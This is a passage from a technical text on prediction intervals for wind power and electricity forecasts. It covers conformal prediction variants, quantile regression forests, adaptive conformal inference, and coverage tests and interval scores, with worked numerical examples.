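where f(y) is the density of all past outcomes and u and v are the ranks of x and y, as shares between 0 and 1. The copula density c measures how much more often this pair of ranks occurs than it would if forecast and outcome were unrelated.

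They compared the copula method with spline quantile regression on simulated wind farms in Illinois and on a real farm in the US Midwest, for quantiles at many levels. On the real farm, the overall share of outcomes below a quantile differed from the nominal level by up to about 8 percentage points with quantile regression and by less than 6 with the copula method. Quantile regression gave slightly narrower intervals, and the two methods had very similar quantile losses.

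The copula method can also update its density estimate at each step, to λ times the old density plus (1 − λ) times a kernel at the latest observation. With λ = 0.999, old observations lose weight at a rate that Bessa and colleagues equate with a window of about 1,000 observations.

To test this, they left two sites with 16% of the total capacity out of the simulated data until October. Without updating, output exceeded the 95% quantile 13.6% of the time. This fell to 8.6% with λ = 0.999 and to 11.5% with λ = 0.995. At λ = 0.99 the estimates became unstable and were worse than without updating. Forgetting old data faster should let the estimates adapt sooner to a change, but it leaves too little data to estimate a whole distribution.

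### Trees and neural networks

Any model trained by minimizing a loss can estimate quantiles if that loss is the quantile loss. Wind and solar forecasters now usually use gradient-boosted trees or neural networks. Both can handle many more inputs, such as weather forecasts for dozens of points around a farm, than a spline or a kernel can.

A regression tree splits past cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether predicted power is above 20% of capacity, and gives each final group the quantile of its own cases. The final groups are therefore error classes with edges learned from the data. Each split is the one that most reduces the loss, so the errors influence the classes, unlike in a clustering algorithm. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to reduce the loss left by the earlier ones, which makes the jumps in the quantile at the class edges smaller.

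A quantile regression forest, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2006, grows several hundred trees on resamples of the data and uses them to weight past cases. If there are 500 trees and every final group contains 10 past cases, a past case that shares a group with the new forecast in 200 trees gets a weight of 200/500 × 1/10 = 0.04. The forest is a kernel method in which the trees determine which cases count as close. Like other methods that reweight past outcomes, it can't produce a quantile beyond the largest outcome in the record.

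A single neural network can estimate all the quantiles. If it outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of non-negative increases, the quantiles never cross.

Flexible models fit their training data too closely, so the intervals between their fitted quantiles tend to be too narrow for new forecasts, just as their residuals are too small. Conformal prediction can correct this by widening the intervals by an amount calculated from held-out errors.

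## Conformal prediction and coverage within each class

Conformal prediction uses ranked past errors to set interval bounds. Average coverage is guaranteed to be at least the nominal level if the next error is exchangeable with the past ones. The method works with any forecasting method, including the quantile curves, trees and neural networks of the previous section. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s, and the usual version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

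### Split conformal prediction

The forecaster sets part of the past data aside and uses only the errors from that part:

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model to the training set.
3. Forecast the n cases in the calibration set and calculate the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
4. Multiply n + 1 by the nominal coverage and round up to a whole number k.
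5. Extend the interval on both sides of the new forecast by the k-th smallest of the n absolute errors.

Suppose the calibration errors are the 27 invented errors from the section on classes, and the nominal coverage is 80%. Then 0.8 × 28 = 22.4, which rounds up to k = 23. The 23rd smallest absolute error is 19, which gives an interval of ±19 points.

The next error falls inside the interval with probability k/(n + 1), here 23/28 or 82%, by the rank argument for past-error intervals. Because k is rounded up, this probability is never below the nominal level. If no two absolute errors are equal, it exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.3 percentage points for 300 errors.

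The result holds for any sample size and any error distribution. It also holds for a poor forecasting model, but the interval is wider because the calibration errors are large. If k is larger than n, there are too few errors for the nominal coverage and the interval has no finite limits. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 absolute errors.

Conformal prediction sets data aside for calibration, and Kath and Ziel (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations with an Application to Day-Ahead and Intraday*, estimate that it needs 25 to 50% more past observations than other methods. They forecast electricity prices and randomly assigned three quarters of the data to training, so that the calibration set would not come from a single season. But neighbouring hours are similar, and a random split puts many of them in different sets. The calibration errors may then be smaller than those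 of real forecasts. Using a calibration period after the training period would avoid this.

Full conformal prediction needs no split. The forecaster adds each candidate outcome to the data in turn, refits the model, and keeps the candidate if its error is not unusually large compared with the others. This takes many refits. In simulations with 150 observations, Qu and colleagues found that split conformal intervals were only slightly longer on average than full conformal intervals.

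### Signed and scaled errors

The ±19 interval has the same width at every forecast level, and most of the errors it leaves out are from the medium class, as with the single pool of errors in the section on classes. The guarantee allows this because it applies only to marginal coverage, the average over all forecasts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25 but cover enough older patients to reach 95% overall.

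To allow for skew, the forecaster can rank the signed errors and, for 80% coverage, let each bound miss up to 10% of outcomes. Since 0.9 × 28 = 25.2, which rounds up to 26, the upper bound uses the 26th smallest error, +20, and the lower bound uses the 26th largest, −27. The interval between them covers 24/28, or 86%. The section on classes used the third smallest and third largest of the same errors. They cover 79%, which is below the nominal level, so conformal prediction doesn't allow that choice.

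With signed errors, the interval still extends the same distances above and below the forecast at every forecast level. Dividing each error by an estimate of its spread makes the width vary, and marginal coverage stays guaranteed even if the estimate is wrong, provided it comes from the training set. In the earlier example of scaling, the three standard deviations came from the same 27 errors that were then ranked, so the next scaled error is not exchangeable with the past ones.

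Spread estimates from the training set are unreliable because training residuals are too small. A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its residuals are a poor guide to how the errors of new forecasts vary. The conformal step compensates with a large multiplier, which restores marginal coverage but does not recover how the spread varies with the forecast level.

### Conformalised quantile regression

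Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating a spread. Their method starts from a lower and an upper quantile curve and corrects the interval between them:

1. Fit the two curves to the training set.
2. Give each calibration case a score. If the outcome is outside the interval between the curves, the score is its distance from the nearer bound. If it is inside, the score is minus that distance.
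3. Find the k-th smallest score, with k as before, and move both bounds outwards by that amount. If the score is negative, this moves them inwards.

For example, suppose the curves give an interval of 10% to 40% of capacity. An outcome of 45% scores +5, one of 7% scores +3 and one of 36% scores −4. If the k-th smallest score in the calibration set is +2, a new interval of 10% to 40% widens to 8% to 42%.

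Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 datasets, including bike rentals and medical spending, with 20 random splits of each. The table shows their results with neural networks at a nominal coverage of 90%. Widths are relative to the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Scaled errors | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |
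| Quantile regression without correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |

The corrected intervals were narrower than the uncorrected ones, partly because Romano and colleagues could tune the quantile levels of the curves without losing the coverage guarantee. Correcting the lower and upper bounds separately, which guarantees coverage at each bound, increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58. An operator who relies on one bound would need the separate correction. The random splits made the data exchangeable, whereas hourly wind power data are not.

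The correction is the same at every forecast level. A correction of +2 points would raise the top of a 0% to 5% interval at a low forecast to 7%, which may be far too much. As *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (2023) points out, coverage under particular conditions therefore depends on how good the quantile curves are.

### Calibration class by class

Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, guarantees coverage within each class. The forecaster sorts the calibration errors into classes that don't overlap and calculates k separately in each. With nine errors per class and a nominal coverage of 80%, k is 8 for absolute errors. The table compares the resulting intervals with those from a single pool.

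| Errors | Forecast of 12% | Forecast of 40% | Forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, one pool | −7% to 31% | 21% to 59% | 61% to 99% |
| Signed, one pool | −15% to 32% | 13% to 60% | 53% to 100% |
| Absolute, by class | 3% to 21% | 13% to 67% | 64% to 96% |
| Signed, by class | 3% to 28% | 13% to 68% | 49% to 96% |

The intervals in the last row are the same as those in the section on classes, because the method there was already conformal prediction. It kept a separate collection of errors for each class and used the errors at the right ranks, and it has the same guarantee if errors within a class are exchangeable.

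This guarantee also holds when the classes become more or less common. In the earlier example with error standard deviations of 2 and 10, a single interval covers 90% of outcomes only if low and mid-range forecasts are equally common. In a windy season when 80% of forecasts are mid-range, its coverage falls to 84%. Intervals calibrated by class still cover 90% of outcomes in each class.

The price is the number of errors that each class needs:

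| Nominal coverage | Absolute errors per class | Signed errors per class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

These are the minimum numbers for a finite interval, and an interval based on so few errors depends on the most extreme ones in the class. When some classes are too small, clustered conformal prediction merges classes with similar error distributions. According to Randahl and colleagues, the guarantee then applies to each cluster, and the coverage of an original class can deviate more if its errors differ from those of the other classes in its cluster.

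The forecaster also has to fix the classes without looking at the calibration errors. A clustering algorithm or a regression tree can define the classes if it uses only the training set.

Randahl and colleagues' package can also guarantee coverage within classes of outcomes. The class of a new outcome isn't known when the forecast is made, so the forecaster tries every class in turn and keeps the outcomes in it that are within that class's bounds. Suppose the forecast is 30% and the calibrated bounds are ±8 points for outcomes below 20%, ±15 for outcomes from 20% to 60% and ±40 for higher ones. No outcome below 20% is within 8 points of the forecast. In the middle class, outcomes from 20% to 45% are within 15 points, and in the high class, outcomes from 60% to 70% are within 40 points. The prediction set therefore has two parts, 20% to 45% and 60% to 70%. Filling the gap gives a single interval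 of 20% to 70%, which will tend to contain the outcome more often than intended.

### Coverage at every exact forecast level

Narrower classes bring the guarantee closer to the individual forecast, but it can't hold at every exact forecast level without making the intervals useless. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a method with 90% coverage, for example, at every exact input value and for every possible distribution must produce intervals that are infinitely wide on average. The only exceptions are values that recur with positive probability, such as a forecast of exactly zero.

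A forecast of exactly 21.37% has probably never occurred. Without assumptions, errors at that level could be completely different from errors at 21.36%, so the record provides no information about them. For a quantity with limits, such as wind power, the same argument means the interval would on average span at least 90% of the range from zero to capacity.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker target, 90% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of forecasts. A 99% interval trivially achieves this, because if such a subgroup had more than 10% misses, those misses alone would exceed 1% of all forecasts. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. For normal errors with constant spread, the 99% interval is 57% wider than the 90% interval.

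This target is hard to meet because a subgroup can be any collection of forecast levels, however scattered. If subgroups must be unbroken ranges of forecast levels, useful intervals become possible with enough data. Barber and colleagues' method finds a bound for every such range that contains the new forecast and uses the widest bound, so its intervals tend to cover the outcome more often than intended.

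The impossibility result also doesn't apply if the forecaster assumes that errors change gradually with the forecast level, as in spline and kernel methods. Coverage at each forecast level can then approach the nominal rate as the record grows, but there is no exact guarantee for a finite record.

### Overlapping groups and weighted coverage

In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023), the forecaster chooses in advance the groups in which coverage must hold, which may overlap. The method fits a bound on the errors by minimizing the quantile loss, and the bound for each forecast is the sum of the coefficients of the groups it belongs to. The fit also includes the new forecast, paired with a candidate outcome. The interval contains every candidate whose error is within the bound fitted with that candidate included.

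The guarantee follows from the property of the quantile loss derived in the previous section. When this loss is minimized, the share of errors within the bound is close to the nominal coverage in every group. The new case is included in the fit and is exchangeable with the others, so it has the same chance of being within the bound.

For independent cases from the same distribution, coverage in a group is at least the nominal level and exceeds it by at most K/((n + 1)π), where K is the number of groups, n is the number of errors and π is the share of forecasts in the group. The upper limit also assumes that the errors have a continuous distribution. With five groups and 1,500 errors, coverage of a 90% interval is between 90% and 91.7% in a group with a fifth of the forecasts. In a group with a twentieth of the forecasts, the upper limit is 96.7%.

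Fitting the bound once, without the new case, is much faster. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, this gave clearly too little coverage when the number of coefficients was 5% or 10% of the number of errors. With five groups and 1,500 errors, that ratio is 0.3%, so the shortfall should be small. In a simulation with four overlapping groups in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026), Gibbs and colleagues' method had accurate coverage in each group, and split conformal prediction did worse.

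Gibbs and colleagues' theorem also covers groups with gradual boundaries. A weight that depends on the forecast replaces all-or-nothing membership in the group, and the guarantee then applies to weighted coverage. With fuzzy membership as the weight, a forecast of 22% counts as 0.3 of a forecast in the low class and 0.7 in the medium class. Weighted coverage is then at least nominal in each class, but it is an average over the class, so coverage can still be too low at one forecast level and too high at another.

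### Fractional membership

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends this approach to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. The method fits the bound once for all new forecasts, so its guarantee is only approximate.

For independent cases from the same distribution, the coverage of a 90% interval in a group differs from 90% by at most

(1/π) × (C√(K/n) + K/n + 0.9√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

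where δ is the probability that this limit fails and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. For a group with a fifth of the forecasts, 5,000 errors and δ = 0.1, the last term alone allows a deviation of 17 percentage points. The formula shows that the deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it is too loose to certify a particular set of intervals.

The same limit applies to fractional membership, which here means the probability that a case belongs to a group the forecaster can't observe. In one test, Bairaktari and colleagues predicted the incomes of people in 31 US states without knowing each person's state. They estimated the probability of each state from other information and calibrated on 4,000 people per state. Average coverage within the states was closer to the target than with split conformal prediction. In a second test, on online comments, their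 method was the most accurate with more than 500 calibration cases per group on average, but a simpler method did better with 250.

A forecast of 22% is known exactly, and its fuzzy membership of 0.7 in the medium class is the degree to which it counts as medium, not the probability that it is medium. The guarantee for hidden groups would suit a condition such as ice on the turbine blades, which is either present or absent. Fuzzy membership functions can only serve as weights, which gives weighted coverage, as with Gibbs and colleagues' method.

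Both methods also use membership differently from adapted resampling:

| | Adapted resampling | Conformal methods with membership weights |
|---|---|---|
| A past error from a forecast of 19% | belongs only to the low class | counts 0.6 in the low class and 0.4 in the medium class |
| Bound for a forecast of 22% | quantile of a mixture of the two classes' errors | 0.3 times the low class's coefficient plus 0.7 times the medium class's |
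| Guarantee | none | weighted coverage within each class, exact or approximate |

The conformal methods therefore blend classes much as averaged quantiles do. In the earlier example, averaged quantiles gave a bound of 12.5 points on the errors at 22%, compared with 14.7 from adapted resampling's mixture. But the conformal methods fit all their coefficients together, so the coefficients needn't equal the quantiles of the separate classes.

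### Drift and serial correlation

All these guarantees fail if the next error comes from a different distribution than the past ones. This happens when a forecaster changes the weather model, when a wind farm gains turbines or when the seasons change. Kath and Ziel advise against conformal prediction for series with strong structural breaks.

Serial correlation is less damaging if the errors are otherwise stable. Qu and colleagues proved that for a stationary series whose values depend only weakly on distant ones, coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows. In simulated data resembling stock market returns, coverage was close to nominal with 100 observations and closer with 200.

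A forecaster who suspects drift can use a sliding window or give recent errors more weight in the ranking. Randahl and colleagues note that any coverage guarantee then depends on the choice of weights. Neither approach adjusts the intervals directly in response to misses.

### The adaptive update

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, changes the nominal coverage after every outcome. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate a and updates it by

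aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(β − mₜ),

where β is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and mₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The next interval has a nominal coverage of 1 − aₜ₊₁.

With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002. After three misses in a row, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.046, so the next interval has a nominal coverage of 95.4%. It then takes 27 hits to return to 0.1. Starting from 0.1, six misses in a row bring the rate below zero and the interval becomes unlimited, which for a wind farm would mean a range from zero to full capacity.

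When the rate falls below 0, the interval is unlimited and can't miss, so the rate rises again. A rate above 1 gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −0.02 and 1.02. With these settings, this means the number of misses can differ from 10% of the forecasts by at most 46, however long the record is. Observed coverage is therefore within one percentage point of 90% after 4,600 forecasts, or about six months of hourly data.

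This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if they are not exchangeable, but it concerns only the long-run share of misses. A forecaster could achieve the same share by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. The intervals are useful only if the underlying forecasts and errors are useful too.

A larger step adapts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, which limits the imbalance to at most 181 misses. They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed miss rate had clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, whose volatility the intervals with the fixed rate failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive update, coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if misses had been independent with a probability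 of 10%.

Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but it required knowing the size of the drift in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that removes this requirement and adapts to changes in the size of the drift.

When errors depend on the forecast level, a single working rate can make coverage worse. If a calm spell produces 50 hits in a row, the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2. When the forecast then moves to the middle range, the interval has a nominal coverage of only 80% just as the errors become larger. A separate rate for each class avoids this. The limit of 46 misses then applies within each class, because the proof doesn't require the forecasts to be consecutive. A class with 5% of hourly forecasts collects 438 a year, so after a year its coverage could still be about 10 points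 from the target.

A lead time of 24 hours also delays changes to the rate by a day, because the forecaster issues another 23 hourly forecasts before learning whether the first interval missed. This delay makes the limit of 46 misses looser.

### Tests on electricity prices and demand

Kath and Ziel tested conformal prediction with scaled errors on three electricity markets. On Nordic prices from the second half of 2013, the method's 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3% of outcomes. Quantile regression averaging, which fits quantile curves to several point forecasts, gave narrower intervals but covered 80.9%.

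Later studies of power prices, which Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) review in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, also found that using recent errors can restore marginal coverage. In one, rolling calibration raised the coverage of three neural network forecasts from 52%, 55% and 72% to the nominal 90%. In another, a feedback rule raised the coverage of 80% intervals in European markets from about 74% to 80%.

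*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly values of electricity demand in New South Wales. Their coverage ranged from 92.7% to 95%, and their longest runs of misses ranged from one to seven in a row. One method, which tunes its own step size, had an infinite average interval width because some of its intervals were unbounded, but its median width was similar to the others'.

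*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) follows six conformal methods over time on French electricity prices, electricity load, weather and wind power. The set of preferred methods changed as data arrived. The adaptive update left the set and later returned for French prices, as did plain split conformal prediction for weather. Performance can also vary with lead time, so the R package *conformalForecast* (2026) reports coverage and width separately for each lead time and over rolling windows.

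In their own test, Agrawal and O'Sullivan used 8,759 hourly British day-ahead prices from 2025. They corrected the lower and upper quantiles from a neural network separately. They calculated the fixed correction from errors in the second half of 2024, and the rolling correction from errors in the latest 60 days. The interval score in the table is the interval's width plus a penalty when the price falls outside it, so lower is better.

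| Intervals | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 90% | Width at 90% (£/MWh) | Interval score at 90% | Prices above £200 covered at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 77.8% | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 6 of 52 |
| Fixed correction | 84.8% | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 6 of 52 |
| Rolling correction | 80.1% | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 10 of 52 |

The rolling correction brought coverage almost exactly to the nominal level at both 80% and 90%, but it did not improve the interval score. The uncorrected 90% intervals were already close to nominal, which left little room for improvement. The corrected intervals also covered only four more of the 52 highest prices, because the correction moved the bounds by the same amount in every hour of the day.

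Those 52 hours were selected by outcome, which makes even good forecasts look poor, as explained in the section on classes. But coverage could have been higher than 10 in 52. A quantile regression forest covered 37 of the same prices with intervals only slightly wider on average, so the inputs did contain some information about when prices would be high. A correction calculated separately for each class of forecast price might have used more of that information, but Agrawal and O'Sullivan pooled the errors from all hours.

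## How coverage and width are measured

Coverage depends only on how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. The interval score also depends on the intervals' width and how far the misses fall outside them, so the rolling correction for British electricity prices could improve coverage without improving the score. Forecasters need several measures, because poor intervals can look good on any one of them.

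### Counting hits at each bound

The hit indicator of an interval is 1 if the outcome falls inside it and 0 if not. Observed coverage is the average of this indicator. A quantile also has an indicator, which is 1 if the outcome is below the quantile and 0 if not. The average of that indicator should equal the quantile's proportion.

Pinson and colleagues point out that checking coverage is not enough, because both of an interval's quantiles have to be right. The Gaussian 95% intervals for exponential errors, for example, had almost exactly the right coverage, but every miss was above the upper bound.

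Hours with no output can make a correct quantile appear wrong. In the earlier example of a farm that stands still 25% of the time, the 10% quantile is zero, so the observed share of outcomes below it is 0%. The forecaster should also calculate the share at or below the quantile, which is 25% here. The quantile is consistent with the data if its nominal proportion, here 10%, lies between the two shares.

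### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of outcomes below each quantile against the nominal proportion. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie close to the diagonal. Pinson and colleagues instead plot the nominal proportion minus the observed share. A positive difference means too few outcomes fall below the quantile, so the quantile is too low.

The table gives the points of such a diagram for the Gaussian formula when the errors follow the shifted exponential distribution from the section on Gaussian intervals.

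| Nominal proportion | Observed share below | Nominal minus observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | +5.0 |
| 10% | 0% | +10.0 |
| 25% | 27.8% | −2.8 |
| 50% | 63.2% | −13.2 |
| 75% | 81.3% | −6.3 |
| 90% | 89.8% | +0.2 |
| 95% | 92.9% | +2.1 |

The seven differences average only −0.7 points, although the median is off by 13. Pinson and colleagues warn against this kind of averaging because positive and negative differences cancel. When forecast distributions are too narrow, for example, the differences are negative below the median and positive above it.

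A histogram of probability integral transforms can show the same information. For each forecast, the probability integral transform is the probability that the forecast distribution gave to values up to the outcome, so it is 0.95 if the outcome equals the 95% quantile. For reliable forecasts of a continuous quantity, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a U-shaped histogram often means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle that they are too wide, and a triangle that they are biased. With 20 bars, the middle 18 together give the coverage of the central 90% interval.

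### Checks by forecast level, lead time and season

A forecaster can obtain 90% coverage by giving the full range of possible outcomes at random 90% of the time and an empty interval otherwise. Coverage is then 90% at every forecast level and lead time and in every season, so these intervals pass all the usual conditional checks. Grouping the intervals by width reveals the problem, because the wide ones contain every outcome and the empty ones contain none.

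Real intervals usually fail in less extreme ways, which the usual groups reveal. Like error classes, the groups must depend on the forecast, not the outcome. Pinson and colleagues divided their Klim forecasts into ten groups of equal size so that none would have very few cases.

Checking each lead time separately shows whether reliability gets worse further ahead. The number of cases can also differ between lead times. At Klim, a new 48-hour weather forecast arrived every six hours, but the power forecast was updated every hour, so a power forecast 48 hours ahead was possible only one hour in six. Pinson and colleagues stopped at 43 hours to have the same number of cases at every lead time.

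Coverage errors in different seasons can cancel over a year. Nominal 90% intervals that cover 95% of outcomes in summer and 85% in winter have about the right coverage over the two seasons. One year of data contains only one winter, so the forecaster can't tell whether that winter was unusual.

Each further grouping also makes false alarms more likely. With ten groups and 18 quantiles there are 180 shares to check, and about nine will lie outside their 95% sampling limits by chance even if all the quantiles are correct. Neighbouring quantiles share most of their hits and misses, so these false alarms tend to occur together and look like a pattern.

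Nor does correct coverage in a group guarantee correct coverage at each forecast level within it, as *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes.

### How precise is observed coverage?

If the hits are independent, observed coverage is a binomial proportion with standard error √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage and n is the number of cases. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) calculates the standard error this way. For 90% coverage and 1,000 cases, it is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points.

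Wind power hits are not independent, because a badly forecast weather front can cause misses for many hours in a row. If hits j hours apart have correlation ρⱼ, n of them carry about as much information about coverage as

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

independent hits. If the correlation is 0.82 between neighbouring hours, 0.82² between hours two apart and so on, the divisor is about 10. The 1,000 cases then count as 100, and the standard error is 3 points.

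An observed coverage of 86% is 4.2 standard errors below 90% in the first case, which is strong evidence against the intervals, but only 1.3 standard errors below in the second, which is unremarkable. A standard error of one percentage point requires 900 independent cases, or 9,000 correlated hours, which is slightly more than a year of data at one lead time. Splitting the data into ten forecast levels leaves far fewer cases at each level.

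Estimating the bounds from a short record adds further variation. The actual coverage of a 90% interval built from 99 past errors has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as calculated earlier, so a fixed set of such intervals may cover 87% of a very large number of test cases even if the method is sound.

Pinson and colleagues suggest adding error bars to reliability diagrams, but the bars have to allow for correlation between hits over time. One way is to use a block bootstrap. The forecaster records hits and misses as ones and zeros, resamples them in whole weeks, calculates coverage for each resample, and uses the spread of the results to set the error bars.

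### Christoffersen's tests

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticized testing only overall coverage when the spread of errors changes over time, because too many hits in calm periods can offset too many misses in volatile ones. Christoffersen's tests therefore examine both the number of misses and their order.

The first test compares the number of misses x among n intervals with the nominal miss rate β:

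LR = 2[x ln(x/(nβ)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − β)))].

If coverage is correct and the hits are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. For intervals with 90% nominal coverage, 140 misses among 1,000 give an LR of 16.0, so the test rejects correct coverage. The same miss rate among 100 intervals gives an LR of 1.6, so the test does not reject.

The second test compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of successive intervals start with a miss, and that the second interval misses in 40 of these 100 pairs and in 60 of the other 900. The overall miss rate is 10%, so the first test does not reject. But misses are six times as frequent after a miss as after a hit (40% against 6.7%). The LR for the second test is 74.7, far above the same threshold of 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test with a threshold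 of 5.99.

The tests were designed for forecasts one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts output 24 hours ahead, every hour, the forecasts issued at noon and 1 p.m. share 23 of their 24 hours, so an unexpected storm can make both miss. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives a weaker condition for this case, under which the hits of an ideal forecast h steps ahead can depend on one another only if they are at most h − 1 steps apart. At a lead time of 24 hours, clusters of misses within a day are therefore not a sign of a fault.

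The first test is also unreliable with such forecasts, because it uses the binomial standard error. Pinson and colleagues cite a simulation with a quantile forecast known to be reliable, in which correlation made the tests' significance levels wrong at every lead time beyond one step. The forecaster can split the record into 24 series, one for each hour of the day, so that the hits in each series are 24 hours apart. But a year then gives only 365 cases per series, and running 24 tests requires a stricter threshold for each.

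A test can fail to reject correct coverage even when the coverage is wrong. With 100 independent cases, the first test does not reject when there are 5 to 16 misses. If the true coverage is 85%, the number of misses falls in that range about two times in three.

Pinson and colleagues argue that a test should start by assuming the method is unreliable, so that rejecting this assumption supports reliability. The forecaster must then specify how large a deviation from nominal coverage matters. For 90% prediction intervals and a limit of 3 percentage points, the evidence supports reliability when a 90% confidence interval for the coverage lies entirely between 87% and 93%. An observed coverage of 90% from 1,000 independent cases meets this condition, with a confidence interval of about 88.4% to 91.6%. With an effective sample size of 100, the interval runs from about 85% to 95%, so the result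 is inconclusive.

### Mean width

The mean width of a set of intervals is the average difference between their upper and lower bounds. It measures sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts, whereas reliability also depends on the outcomes. Pinson and colleagues plot mean width against nominal coverage, separately for different lead times and forecast levels. The plot shows, for example, whether one method has narrower 50% intervals than another but wider 90% ones.

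Interval widths can differ greatly from their average, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots, which show the spread. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* divides the mean width by the range of the outcomes, so that widths can be compared across datasets with different units. For a wind farm, capacity is a steadier divisor, because one extreme hour can change the range.

The same paper measures how much the intervals adapt by dividing the standard deviation of the widths by their mean. This ratio is zero for intervals of constant width. But it is 1/3 for the forecaster who switches at random between the full range and an empty interval, so a high value does not mean the widths vary for good reasons.

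### The interval score and the quantile score

The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds a penalty for misses to the width. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − β and an outcome y, it is

- u − l if y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/β)(l − y) if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/β)(y − u) if y is above it.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, 2/β is 20, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. The table compares a narrow and a wide 90% interval around a forecast of 30% of capacity.

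| Outcome | Score of 25% to 35% | Score of 15% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 30 |
| 38% | 70 | 30 |
| 48% | 270 | 90 |

The narrow interval is better if the outcome is 33% and much worse if it is 38%, so a single case doesn't settle which interval is better overall. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the narrow interval's score averages 10.2 and the wide one's 30.0. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the narrow interval averages 89.1 and the wide one 41.7. The correct interval for that spread, ±16.4 points, averages 41.3.

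The quantile score is the quantile loss from the section on quantile regression, used to evaluate new forecasts instead of to fit a model. The interval score is 2/β times the sum of the quantile scores of its two bounds. For the interval from 25% to 35% and an outcome of 38%, the quantile score is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 for the 5% quantile and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for the 95% quantile. These add up to 3.5, and multiplying by 2/β = 20 gives 70, as in the table.

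A forecaster who issues many quantiles can add up their scores, as Pinson and colleagues do for the 18 quantiles at Klim. The continuous ranked probability score, used for the US energy projections, is twice the average quantile score over all proportions from 0 to 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work makes lower scores better. Some papers, including that of Pinson and colleagues, reverse the sign so that higher is better, and in theirs the best possible score is zero.

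Scores are not very sensitive to coverage errors where outcomes lie close together. If the true 10% quantile is 0.5% of capacity and the forecaster puts it at zero, the average quantile score worsens by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points, but the share of outcomes below the forecast quantile can fall from 10% to zero.

### Proper scores and the coverage width-based criterion

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. The quantile score is proper because its expected value is lowest when forecasters state the quantile of the distribution they believe (see the section on quantile regression). The interval score is also proper for central intervals because it is proportional to the sum of two quantile scores.

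A score can easily look sensible without being proper. Suppose a score adds 0.05 for each point of width and subtracts 1 for a hit, so that lower scores are better. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 2 points, the correct 90% interval has a width of 6.6 and an average score of −0.57. An empty interval scores 0, which is worse. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct interval averages +0.74, so the empty interval is better. A forecaster would therefore get the best score by giving no range in the hours when uncertainty is greatest. Askanazi and colleagues call this problem Casella's paradox.

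The coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Abbas Khosravi and co-authors used for forecasts of wind power, electricity demand and prices, has a related flaw. With mean width w, nominal coverage 1 − β and observed coverage b, it is

- w if b is at least 1 − β
- w × (1 + e^(η(1 − β − b))) if b is lower,

where η is a positive number that the user chooses. Lower values are better.

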